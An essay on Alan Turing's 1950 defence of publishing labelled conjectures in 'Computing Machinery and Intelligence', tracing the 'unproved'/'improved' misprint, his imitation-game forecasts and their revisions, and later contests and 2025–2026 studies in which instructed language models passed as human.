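# Turing's defence of conjecture in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence"

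## What Turing wrote in 1950, and the misprint in many copies

In October 1950, the English mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper on whether machines can think, in *Mind*, a quarterly review of psychology and philosophy. Turing (1950) predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fairly often pass for a human in a short typed conversation. He offered this as a belief, without proof, and defended printing it a few lines later. He wrote that scientists do not move only from one established fact to the next, that a conjecture does no harm if its author labels it as one, and that conjectures are worth having because they suggest research. This defence, the conjecture passage, takes up four sentences on page 442. "Conjecture" is Turing's own word for a statement that somebody believes and puts forward without having proved it.

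Turing (1912–1954) never described himself as a philosopher, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, but "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is among the modern papers philosophers cite most often. "On Computable Numbers" (1936–7) had already made his name. It introduced the universal machine, a single device that can do the work of any other computing machine, given the right instructions. He spent the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In September 1948 he became chief programmer of the computer project at the University of Manchester, where engineers had just built the first digital computer to store its own program. His rank there was Reader, one step below professor.

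### The quarrel of 1949

By 1950 Turing had been arguing about thinking machines in the newspapers for four years. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, a historical study of the paper's origins, goes back to November 1946, when the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain". Hartree held that a computer does only what its designer and operator have thought out beforehand. In an interview published the same week, Turing predicted that people would one day find it no harder to put a question to a machine than to a person, "possibly in 30 years".

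A harder challenge came from Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, who gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in London on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. *The Times* reported the speech and asked Manchester for a reply. As Gonçalves recounts, Turing answered that he did not see why the machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the best audience for a machine's sonnet would be another machine. Two weeks later the *British Medical Journal* printed the oration, and its editorial commented on Turing's remark about sonnets, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

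Turing had also told *The Times* that the Manchester research would show how far the machine could think for itself. His biographer Andrew Hodges says in *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, that this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose. Neither Max Newman, the mathematician who directed it, nor F. C. Williams, who led the engineers, would have said anything like it. So Turing had some reason to keep such beliefs to himself. He never names anyone who wanted him to, but this background makes the word "concealing" in the conjecture passage easier to understand.

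Dorothy Emmet, Manchester's professor of philosophy, then called a seminar for 27 October 1949. According to Jonathan Swinton in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, she wanted to grapple with Turing's claims that computers were going to think. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to a chair of social studies, circulated a statement beforehand, which Blum (2010) prints in *Michael Polanyi*. Polanyi argued from Gödel's theorem, which shows that a consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic always leaves some questions undecided. He said that a human mind can reflect on the rules and see the answer anyway, which no machine can do.

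The meeting wandered, according to the surviving notes, which Jack Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Jefferson would admit that the respiratory system is mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". Turing explained that a machine which arrives at a contradiction can go back and look at what led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this. Turing said that mathematicians do, and somebody murmured, "are mathematicians human beings?"

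Gonçalves believes a second meeting followed shortly before Christmas, and that Jefferson and Turing had their liveliest exchange there. His evidence is a participant's Christmas card and Jefferson's later memory of Turing cycling home through winter rain. He also says the October notes show no exchange between the two men, but he overlooks the one about mathematicians. Turing's own copy of the oration is stronger evidence. He had it while writing in January 1950 and marked the demand for a sonnet in pencil.

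In a 1960 postscript, quoted in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Jefferson described his oration as "a protest against jumping to conclusions". A forecast that gave a date for machines passing as people would strike such a critic as that kind of jump. Turing was also writing to persuade. Robin Gandy, his friend and only doctoral student, recalled that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda".

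### The imitation game

Until late 1949, Turing usually used chess as his example of machine intelligence. Gonçalves argues that he gave it up because Polanyi was unimpressed that a machine could follow rules anyone can specify. Conversation was a better answer to Polanyi and to Jefferson's objection about sonnets.

Turing begins with a party game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator (C) in another. C knows them only as X and Y and asks them questions, which they answer in type so that their voices don't identify them. At the end C must say which is the man. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though A can claim to be telling it too. Turing then puts a machine in A's place and asks whether C will be wrong as often as before. That question replaces "Can machines think?", which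 he thought too vague to work with.

A few pages later he restates the game with a man as B, so that C has to tell a machine from a man. Scholars still argue over whether the machine should imitate a woman or a human being in general, but the conjecture passage does not depend on the answer. From here on, "the imitation game" means the version in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine, and must say which one it is.

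The players may boast and lie, but the interrogator, C, cannot demand practical demonstrations. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge ("I never could write poetry"). Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and replies 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

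Turing allowed only digital computers to play, and he expected readers to ask why nobody tried the experiment with existing computers. His short answer was that he wanted to know whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well". His question was therefore about the future from the start, and he had to make predictions to say anything definite about it.

### The two predictions

The first forecast is the game prediction. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game well enough that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Storage capacity is a machine's memory in binary digits, calculated as the base-two logarithm of the number of states the machine can be in. A wheel with three positions,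 for example, has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Turing put the capacity of the Manchester machine, the computer he worked with, at about 165,000. He was therefore assuming roughly 6,000 times as much memory, or about 125 megabytes.

The 70 per cent is the interrogator's success rate. If C is right at most 70 per cent of the time, C mistakes the machine for the human at least 30 per cent of the time. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right 50 per cent of the time, so Turing's machine does not have to be indistinguishable from a person. Suppose that C identifies the machine with certainty in a fraction *s* of games and guesses in the rest. C is then right in *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of all games, which is 0.7 when *s* is 0.4. On this simple model, the prediction holds even if C identifies the machine without guessing in two games out of five.

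The prediction has other limits. It concerns an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, so it leaves out experts and long interviews. Turing says that it will be *possible* to programme such a computer, which is weaker than saying that somebody will have done it. He also does not call 70 per cent a pass mark for thinking. The standard he set when he introduced the game was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man and the woman, and he gives no figure for that.

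Turing calls the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He nevertheless believes that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion will have changed so much that a person can speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This is a forecast about how people will talk, so it could come true whatever machines are really doing inside. Jefferson thought such usage a corruption of language. The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays quotes him in *Can Machines Think?* (1952) as saying that if people say that wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". Turing's forecast is consistent with the first page of his paper, where he refuses to settle the question by a Gallup poll and calls the idea absurd, because it leaves open whether what most people say in 2000 will be right.

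### The conjecture passage

Turing's defence follows immediately: "I believe further that no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs." "These beliefs" covers both predictions and his verdict, which no experiment could confirm, that the original question is meaningless. He phrases the sentence as another belief, but it works as advice to say what you think. He leaves the reason for it to the next three sentences.

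Turing next turns to what he calls "the popular view", that scientists go "inexorably" from one "well-established fact" to another without any "unproved conjecture" ever influencing them. He rejects it as "quite mistaken". He gives no example and names nobody who holds the view, but he hardly needs to, since a single counterexample would refute it. Refuting it shows only that conjectures sometimes influence scientists, not that they should, and still less that scientists should publish them.

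His opponents would mostly have agreed with this part. At the October seminar Newman had proposed that students of the brain start "like the atomists with a 'billiard ball' hypothesis", one that is "obviously wrong, yet which is after all a point of departure". According to the notes, Jefferson and the physiologist J. Z. Young agreed. Polanyi went further in his 1950 paper "Scientific Beliefs", which Blum describes as an attack on positivism, in particular on the hope of a method that would produce universally valid results as a calculating machine does. Polanyi inscribed an offprint of it to Turing "with best thanks". Turing may have taken some of this from these men or may have thought it already. Either way, the dispute in Manchester was about one conjecture and how confidently to assert it, and hardly about whether science uses conjectures.

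Turing then adds a condition: "Provided it is made clear which are proved facts and which are conjectures". If an author meets it, he says, "no harm can result". The condition is advice about how to write, but "no harm can result" is a factual claim that rules out harm of any kind to anybody. Turing gives no reason for it, and people who argue over AI forecasts still disagree about whether it is true. He follows his own advice, opening each prediction with "I believe" but telling the reader to "accept it as a fact" that engineers have built digital computers which closely mimic a human clerk doing sums.

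In the last sentence, Turing gives his reason for valuing conjectures: "Conjectures are of great importance since they suggest useful lines of research." A conjecture need not be true to be valuable in this way, as Newman's billiard balls illustrate, but it must give somebody something to try.

Turing argues that hiding a conjecture serves no useful purpose, because publishing it with a clear label suggests research and can do no harm. His remark about the popular view answers the objection that real scientists do not behave like this. He gives a short reason for the benefit but only asserts the absence of harm. The argument needs both claims, because if a clearly labelled conjecture could do damage, there might be a useful purpose in keeping quiet about it, and the argument would have to weigh the harm against the benefit.

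Turing does not defend every kind of guesswork either. On page 443 he considers the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings and not to machines. He replies in the objector's own terms that this limits God's omnipotence. God could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and perhaps to a machine, in which case its builders would only be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing then dismisses this line of argument with the words "However, this is mere speculation", less than a page after praising conjectures. He never explains the difference between the two. The most likely difference is that a programmer can work towards a machine that plays the imitation game, while nobody can do anything to find out whether an elephant has a soul.

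### "Unproved" and "improved"

*Mind* printed "unproved conjecture". The Turing Digital Archive's *Turing Quotes* page, from King's College, Cambridge, has the same wording and cites image 10 of item AMT/B/19. The item's image numbers follow the journal's page numbers (image 3 is page 435, image 10 is page 442), so it is probably a copy of the *Mind* printing rather than a separate manuscript. The Archive's quotation begins at "The popular view", so it omits the sentence about concealing beliefs, which connects the passage to the predictions.

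Many readers see "improved" where Turing wrote "unproved". In a copy of the paper on an MIT course site, for example, the popular view is that scientists are never influenced by "any improved conjecture". The misprint removes Turing's contrast between facts that scientists have established and ideas they have not, which he repeats in the next sentence with "proved facts" and "conjectures". It also raises the irrelevant question of what the conjecture has improved on. A typesetter or scanning software could easily make this mistake, because "un" and "im" both consist of four upright strokes.

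The course copy appears to come from *Computers and Thought*, the anthology that Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published in 1963. The scan has no title page, but its pages are numbered from 11, where Turing's paper starts in the anthology, and the running head "Artificial Intelligence" also matches. The copy has a second wrong word on page 15, where a computer's operations are "replaced over and over again"; in *Mind* they are "repeated".

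A web copy headed *turing test*, on a University of Potsdam site, also has "improved". It cites *Mind* as its source but refers to "page 22" for Jefferson's words about the sonnet. Those words are on page 22 of the course copy but on pages 445 and 446 of *Mind*, so the Potsdam text must derive from the later edition. It also contains scanning errors that the course copy lacks, such as "Powers If" for "powers of", which suggests that somebody scanned the book a second time. Since both scans have the same wrong word, "improved" was probably on the printed page.

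The error may have begun there, or the typesetter of 1963 may have copied it from an earlier reprint. James R. Newman had already reprinted Turing's paper in *The World of Mathematics* in 1956. Anyone who takes the text from a copy like the Potsdam one, and the reference from its heading, will wrongly attribute the misprinted word to *Mind*.

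## How Turing supported the conjecture and turned it into research, 1950 to 1952

Turing claims that conjectures do no harm as long as writers label them as conjectures. In the rest of the paper he separates his own conjectures from facts with some care, apart from one bad lapse.

### What he could prove and what he could not

Turing's firmest statement is on page 438, where he asks readers to accept "as a fact" that digital computers exist, which anyone could check by visiting Manchester. His claim that these computers are universal is nearly as firm. A discrete-state machine jumps between definite states, and a table can fully describe what it will do next. Given that table, and enough storage and speed, a digital computer can mimic any such machine. So if any discrete-state machine can play the imitation game well, a digital computer can too. On page 442 Turing therefore reduces his question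 to whether somebody could give a computer adequate storage, enough speed and an appropriate programme.

Universality does not show that such a programme exists. The brain plays the game well, but Turing grants that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine" and replies only that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. His example is the differential analyser, a machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for π could pass for one by choosing at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 chosen 55 per cent of the time. This makes it plausible that a computer could imitate a brain, but nobody knew the corresponding probabilities for a person's conversation.

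After answering nine objections, Turing admits on page 454 that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". If he had any, he adds, he would not have taken such pains over his opponents' fallacies. He then offers two analogies. The first compares an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thinks most human minds are like the small pile, but a few turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asks whether a machine could do the same. The second compares the mind to an onion. We strip off each operation that we can explain mechanically, and either we reach the "real" mind or we find that the last skin has nothing in it. Neither analogy is evidence, and Turing acknowledges that they are meant to persuade, describing them as "recitations tending to produce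 belief".

The lapse concerns telepathy. On page 453 Turing calls the statistical evidence for it "overwhelming" and writes of "these new facts". He suggests putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". Few scientists now think that evidence showed anything. Turing was sincere, which exposes a weakness in the proviso. An author can label as conjecture only what he recognises as conjecture, so honest mistakes can still mislead a reader who trusts the labels.

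Turing says on page 455 that the "only really satisfactory support" for his predictions will come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". The experiment would test his prediction about the game but not his prediction about how people would talk. A failed experiment would not settle much, because Turing had forecast what would be possible, and somebody might still write a better programme. He then asks what to do in the meantime.

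### Storage, speed and sixty programmers

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the lower estimates, and he believed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of this capacity and that visual impressions took up most of the rest. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, "at any rate against a blind man", who would have no visual memories for the interrogator to ask about. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹.

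The target of 10⁹ digits was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine. Turing also itemises that machine's storage as 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 digits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 digits each and about 300 digits elsewhere. These add up to 174,380, slightly more than his round figure of 165,000, which lowers the factor to about 5,700. He thought 10⁷ digits "very practicable" with the techniques of 1950, so engineers had fifty years to increase storage by another factor of 100. The target is the weak point because it is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain and a millionth of the highest, so it depends heavily on Turing's guesses about the size of the brain's store and how little of it conversation needs. He marks both guesses as his own opinion.

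Speed worried him less. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he thought this margin would probably be enough.

That left the programme. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. At 365 days a year, they would produce

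60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

so the arithmetic is right, provided that nobody takes a day off. With 250 working days a year, the job would need eighty people. The estimate also assumes that they must fill the entire store by hand, and that "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that Turing must have known from experience how much programmers throw away. (Muggleton also credits him with foreseeing a gigabyte of storage, but 10⁹ binary digits is an eighth of that.)

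A worse difficulty was that nobody knew what the sixty workers should write. In his 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer cannot get enough paper, and would not know what to write even with enough of it.

### The child machine

Turing concludes that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and he looks for one by asking how an adult mind comes to be as it is. His answer is its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer could therefore produce an adult mind by writing a child's and having somebody teach it. Turing hopes that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so something like it would be easy to programme. He expects the teaching to take about as much work as teaching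 a human child. He gives no figure, but several teachers working for twenty years would still do far less than the 3,000 years of work needed to write the adult mind by hand.

By this stage Turing's prediction has suggested a line of research, which is what he says conjectures do. His estimate of the labour involved makes programming an adult mind directly look impractical, so he proposes an alternative that an experimenter could start on in 1950. The experimenter builds a child machine, tries to teach it, sees how well it learns, then alters the design and tries again. Turing compares this with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. He expects the process to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think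 of a change that will cure it. But the plan relies on another conjecture, that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and Turing offers no evidence for it. If children are born with a great deal of mechanism, the experimenter would have to do much of the programming that Turing hoped to avoid.

The simplest teaching method uses rewards and punishments. The builder arranges the machine so that events shortly before a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events leading up to a reward signal become more likely to recur. Turing points out that this does not require the machine to feel anything. He had already tried the idea in his "P-type" machine, which had one input for "pleasure" and another for "pain" (Proudfoot, 2017).

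He also saw that this method is limited, because a teacher who can only reward or punish conveys at most one binary digit of information per signal. Turing imagines a child who has to guess the text of "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren learned by heart, and receives a blow for every wrong guess. At one signal a second, day and night, a teacher would need almost 32 years to convey 10⁹ binary digits.

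The teacher therefore needs "unemotional" channels as well. Rewards and punishments would first train the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, which the teacher could then mostly use instead. In one version the machine has a built-in system of logic and stores propositions under headings that include "well-established facts, conjectures, mathematically proved theorems" and statements given by an authority. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores as a fact that the teacher said this. It combines this with another stored fact, that everything the teacher says is true, and infers the order itself. Once the order counts as well established, the machine automatically carries it out.

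This closely resembles the proviso, applied to a machine. The machine can store a conjecture under its own heading, but it carries out an order only once it has classed that order as established. The scheme shares the proviso's weakness, since the machine treats as fact whatever its teacher tells it.

Muggleton distinguishes learning with built-in logic and background knowledge from learning on blank sheets, and says that Turing recommends the former as the most promising strategy. Turing is less definite, saying that "opinions may vary" about how complex the child machine should be. He does not know whether it should start with chess or spoken English, and thinks people should try both.

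He also recommends a random element, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and many kinds of behaviour probably would. He illustrates this with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example doesn't help his case much, because the only answer is 81, and a methodical search starting at 51 finds it on the thirty-first try.

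By 1950 Turing had taught one child machine "a few things", but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success. He discussed it further in a radio broadcast in January 1952, the script of which is in Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004). He said the machine had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. The neurosurgeon Jefferson asked, "But who was learning, you or the machine?" Turing supposed that they both were. He still hoped for a "snowball effect", in which each thing the machine learned would make the next easier to learn.

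In June 1950, four months before the *Mind* paper appeared, Turing used the Manchester computer to investigate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Turing hoped to find one that did not. He reported in *Some Calculations of the Riemann Zeta-Function* (1953) that he ran the machine from one afternoon until the next morning and found no exception. He verified the hypothesis up to a height of 1,540, a little beyond the 1,468 that E. C. Titchmarsh had reached. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written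 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof means that Turing had been looking for a zero that does not exist. The search was still useful, because he devised a way of checking that a computer has missed no zeros, and later searchers adopted it. Finding one zero off the critical line would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, but the search could not have proved it, however many zeros it found on the line. The reverse is true of the game prediction, since one successful machine would confirm that a computer can play the game, but no number of failures could show that it is impossible.

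### The forecast on the radio

A BBC producer, Archibald Clow, met Turing in 1950 and found him reluctant to talk about the *Mind* paper. Diane Proudfoot quotes Clow's memo in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Clow suspected that the paper had been poorly received and that this was making Turing "excessively cautious". This was a guess, and the talk Turing gave on 15 May 1951 does little to support it.

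In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing repeated the end-of-century date but dropped the figures. He thought it "probable" that by then a machine could be programmed so that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was answering. This sounds more ambitious than the 1950 forecast, since an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time does not find guessing extremely difficult. He was just as plain that this was a conjecture: "This only represents my opinion; there is plenty of room for others." He said that a computer would probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester machine to imitate anything as complicated as a brain. He had "nothing worth putting before a jury" on how to programme it, only the belief that the process should be close to teaching.

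About a month later, Turing sounded less hopeful in a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves (2024) prints in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. He wrote that a machine would need immensely more storage than anybody had, "and possibly more than we shall ever have", and that even with enough storage, people might never find the right programme. He was writing about imitating a brain, which is a bigger job than keeping up a five-minute conversation.

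The 1952 discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, aired on 14 and 23 January. The speakers were Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing described a new form of the test, in which a jury questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine. The machine passes if it deceives "a considerable proportion" of the jury. Newman said the test would be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say".

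No recording of the broadcast survives. Copeland took his text from a BBC script marked as not checked against the broadcast, and Proudfoot says in IEEE Spectrum that all four speakers changed their lines beforehand, Turing most of all. But she has studied the scripts, including the one the speakers used on air, and she also gives "at least 100 years" as Turing's words. The wording is therefore probably right, though it is less clear what he was forecasting.

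| | *Mind*, 1950 | BBC talk, 1951 | BBC discussion, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In about fifty years | End of the century | At least 100 years away |
| Judges | An average interrogator | Not stated | A jury without experts on machines |
| Players | A man and a machine together | A man or a machine | One at a time, man or machine |
| Time limit | Five minutes | None stated | None stated |
| Standard | Judge right at most 70 per cent of the time | "Extremely difficult to guess" | To "stand any chance" (Newman's phrase) |

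Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000, citing his 1952 answer. This goes too far, because it leaves out what Turing had told the same radio network eight months earlier. Copeland more cautiously suggests that in 1952 Turing had a more substantial success in mind, in which a machine deceives jurors as often as a man passes for a woman in the original party game. But nobody in the 1952 discussion mentions that game.

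The 1952 test differs from the 1950 one mainly in having no time limit and in having the jurors question the players one at a time. Allowing "no questions barred" changes little, since Turing had let the interrogator ask about almost anything in 1950. Copeland points out that jurors who are determined not to be fooled tend to take people for machines. At a contest in 2000 they did so ten times and never took a machine for a person. This tendency makes the 1952 version harder for the machine, so Turing could consistently have expected success at the five-minute game by 2000 and at the open-ended one after 2050.

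The 1951 talk does not fit this explanation well, because Turing gave the early date there without any time limit. He had probably also become more cautious. In 1950 he thought computers were probably already fast enough, but in the 1952 discussion he said that time was where "all the real technical difficulty" lay.

### Whether Turing meant the experiment

Gonçalves doubts that Turing wanted anybody to carry out the imitation game. He argued in his thesis, *As máquinas vão pensar* (2020), that it can only have been a thought experiment. In *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he asks whether Turing meant people to recruit players for a practical game, and answers, "No, absolutely not."

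Gonçalves concludes that the experiment stands for a future in which people talk of thinking machines as a matter of course, and that Turing described it to get research on learning machines started. He notes that Turing keeps changing who plays and never says how many interrogators there should be. He also cites a 1948 report in which Turing expected "the actual production of the machines" to sway his critics and did not mention a decisive experiment. On page 455, the call for an experiment comes just after the "recitations tending to produce belief" and just before Turing asks what steps to take now. Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) adds that Turing took from Bertrand Russell the view that debate can expose inconsistency but cannot discover new facts. Turing therefore debated his critics in one section and proposed a long research project in the next.

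The point about research is convincing, and it matches the use Turing himself gives for conjectures. "Absolutely not" is much harder to reconcile with page 436, where Turing imagines a reader asking why nobody tries the experiment at once, with "a number of interrogators" and "statistics compiled". He replies that he is not asking about the computers of 1950, rather than objecting that the reader has taken him too literally. In 1952 he also explained that each juror should judge many times and sometimes meet a man, because otherwise jurors could say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. That precaution matters mainly to someone who imagines running the test. It is also unsurprising that he left out details fifty years ahead of time. He could want the experiment run in 2000 and still use it in 1950 to recruit researchers.

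Gonçalves goes further and argues that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He relies on Turing's remark that a taught machine would pick up human fallibility without special coaching, and on Turing's warning that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they produce a structure planned in advance. Gonçalves attributes the warning to the 1951 BBC talk, but it comes from a Manchester lecture of about the same year, as he correctly stated in an earlier article. Turing was less strict about the game itself. In the *Mind* paper he describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes arithmetical mistakes on purpose, and in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", including spelling mistakes and pauses before answering. He thought teaching was the most promising way to produce a good player,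 but he did not disqualify machines built in other ways.

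## What became of the prediction, up to 2026

Turing's prediction about the imitation game had not come true by 2000, but it had by 2025. Ordinary computers had the memory he specified by 2000, although the first systems known to have clearly succeeded at the game needed far more. His prediction about how people would speak of machines thinking had also failed by 2000, and it is at best half right today.

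### The game in 2000

Hugh Loebner, an entrepreneur, had run an annual prize contest for chatbots since the early 1990s. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, brought the contest there in 2000 because Turing's prediction was for that year. "It would be interesting to see how the prediction compares with the reality," Moor said in *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), an article in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. The article reversed the prediction, giving the interrogator only a 30 per cent chance of being right.

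Six programmes and four people took part. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen, whereas Turing had expected at most 70. One question that worked well was what the letter M looks like upside down. The 91 per cent probably makes the programmes look better than they were, because some of the judges' mistakes were taking people for computers. Copeland counted ten such mistakes in 2000, apparently at this contest, and none in which a judge took a programme for a person.

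Moor concluded in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) that the contest and the lack of any serious competitor from AI research disconfirmed the prediction. The second reason is better, because Turing had said only that such a programme would be possible, and the failure of six chatbots can't show that it was impossible. Leading researchers also despised the contest. Gonçalves recounts that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, urged Loebner in 1995 to "revoke his stupid prize". But nobody outside the contest had a better programme to enter.

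Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, had reached much the same view when he accepted the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *What Next?*, Gray (1999) judged chatbots "still a long way from passing the Turing Test" and saw nothing on track to pass it within a decade. He expected a machine to pass within fifty years, and one did after about twenty-six.

### How the forecast became a pass mark

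Gray also wrote that a computer passes if it fools the judge 30 per cent of the time, which Turing never said. Gray's reason seems to be that in the original party game, with a man imitating a woman, the judge is "right about 70% of the time". If that were so, a machine that met Turing's standard by doing as well as the man would fool the judge in 30 per cent of games, the same figure as in Turing's forecast. But Gray cites no experiment, and Turing gives no figure for the human players.

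Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, reported that no machine in a 2008 contest had achieved "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". The University of Reading held another contest at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, and announced the next day that a program had passed the Turing test "for the very first time". Its announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), named the winner as Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy.

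One of the thirty judges, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes five sessions of five minutes, each with a person on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other. To pass, a machine had to fool judges more than 30 per cent of the time, according to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014). That meant fooling at least ten of the thirty, and Goostman fooled exactly ten, according to RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?*.

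HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* objected that the organisers had mistaken a prediction about the year 2000 for a definition of passing. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) argued that Turing was predicting success at something much easier than his test, since a 70 per cent rate of correct identification is well above chance. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* called the prediction a "throwaway remark".

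The critics are right about the pass mark, but Goostman's result is still evidence about Turing's forecast. Judges were correct in twenty of thirty verdicts, or 67 per cent, just under Turing's limit of 70. With so few verdicts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of judges fooled runs from about 19 to 51 per cent. The university announced that Goostman had passed the Turing test, but it had only weak evidence that Turing's prediction had come true, fourteen years late.

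### The prediction comes true

Much stronger evidence came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Large language models, the software behind today's chatbots, learn from vast quantities of text to produce plausible continuations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment.

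The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was human. The median game had eight messages.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some versions a "persona", with instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine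 as the human. Turing's prediction requires at least 30%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 |

Both systems with a persona easily beat Turing's figure of 30 per cent, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, the same two models reached 30 per cent with the Prolific volunteers but narrowly missed it with the students, who may have had an advantage because they shared a campus with the human player. Turing forecast that people would be able to *programme* a computer to play well, and writing its instructions is part of that, so the need for a persona does not count against his prediction.

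ELIZA's score also bears on the suggestion in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* that one could argue ELIZA had fulfilled the prediction some thirty-five years early. In these experiments it fell short with both groups, though only narrowly with the Prolific volunteers. Some people chose it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Interrogators in 1966 had no polite chatbots to compare it with, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would have voted.

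Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. When the models were given the persona, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. The extra time reduced ELIZA's rate to 17 per cent.

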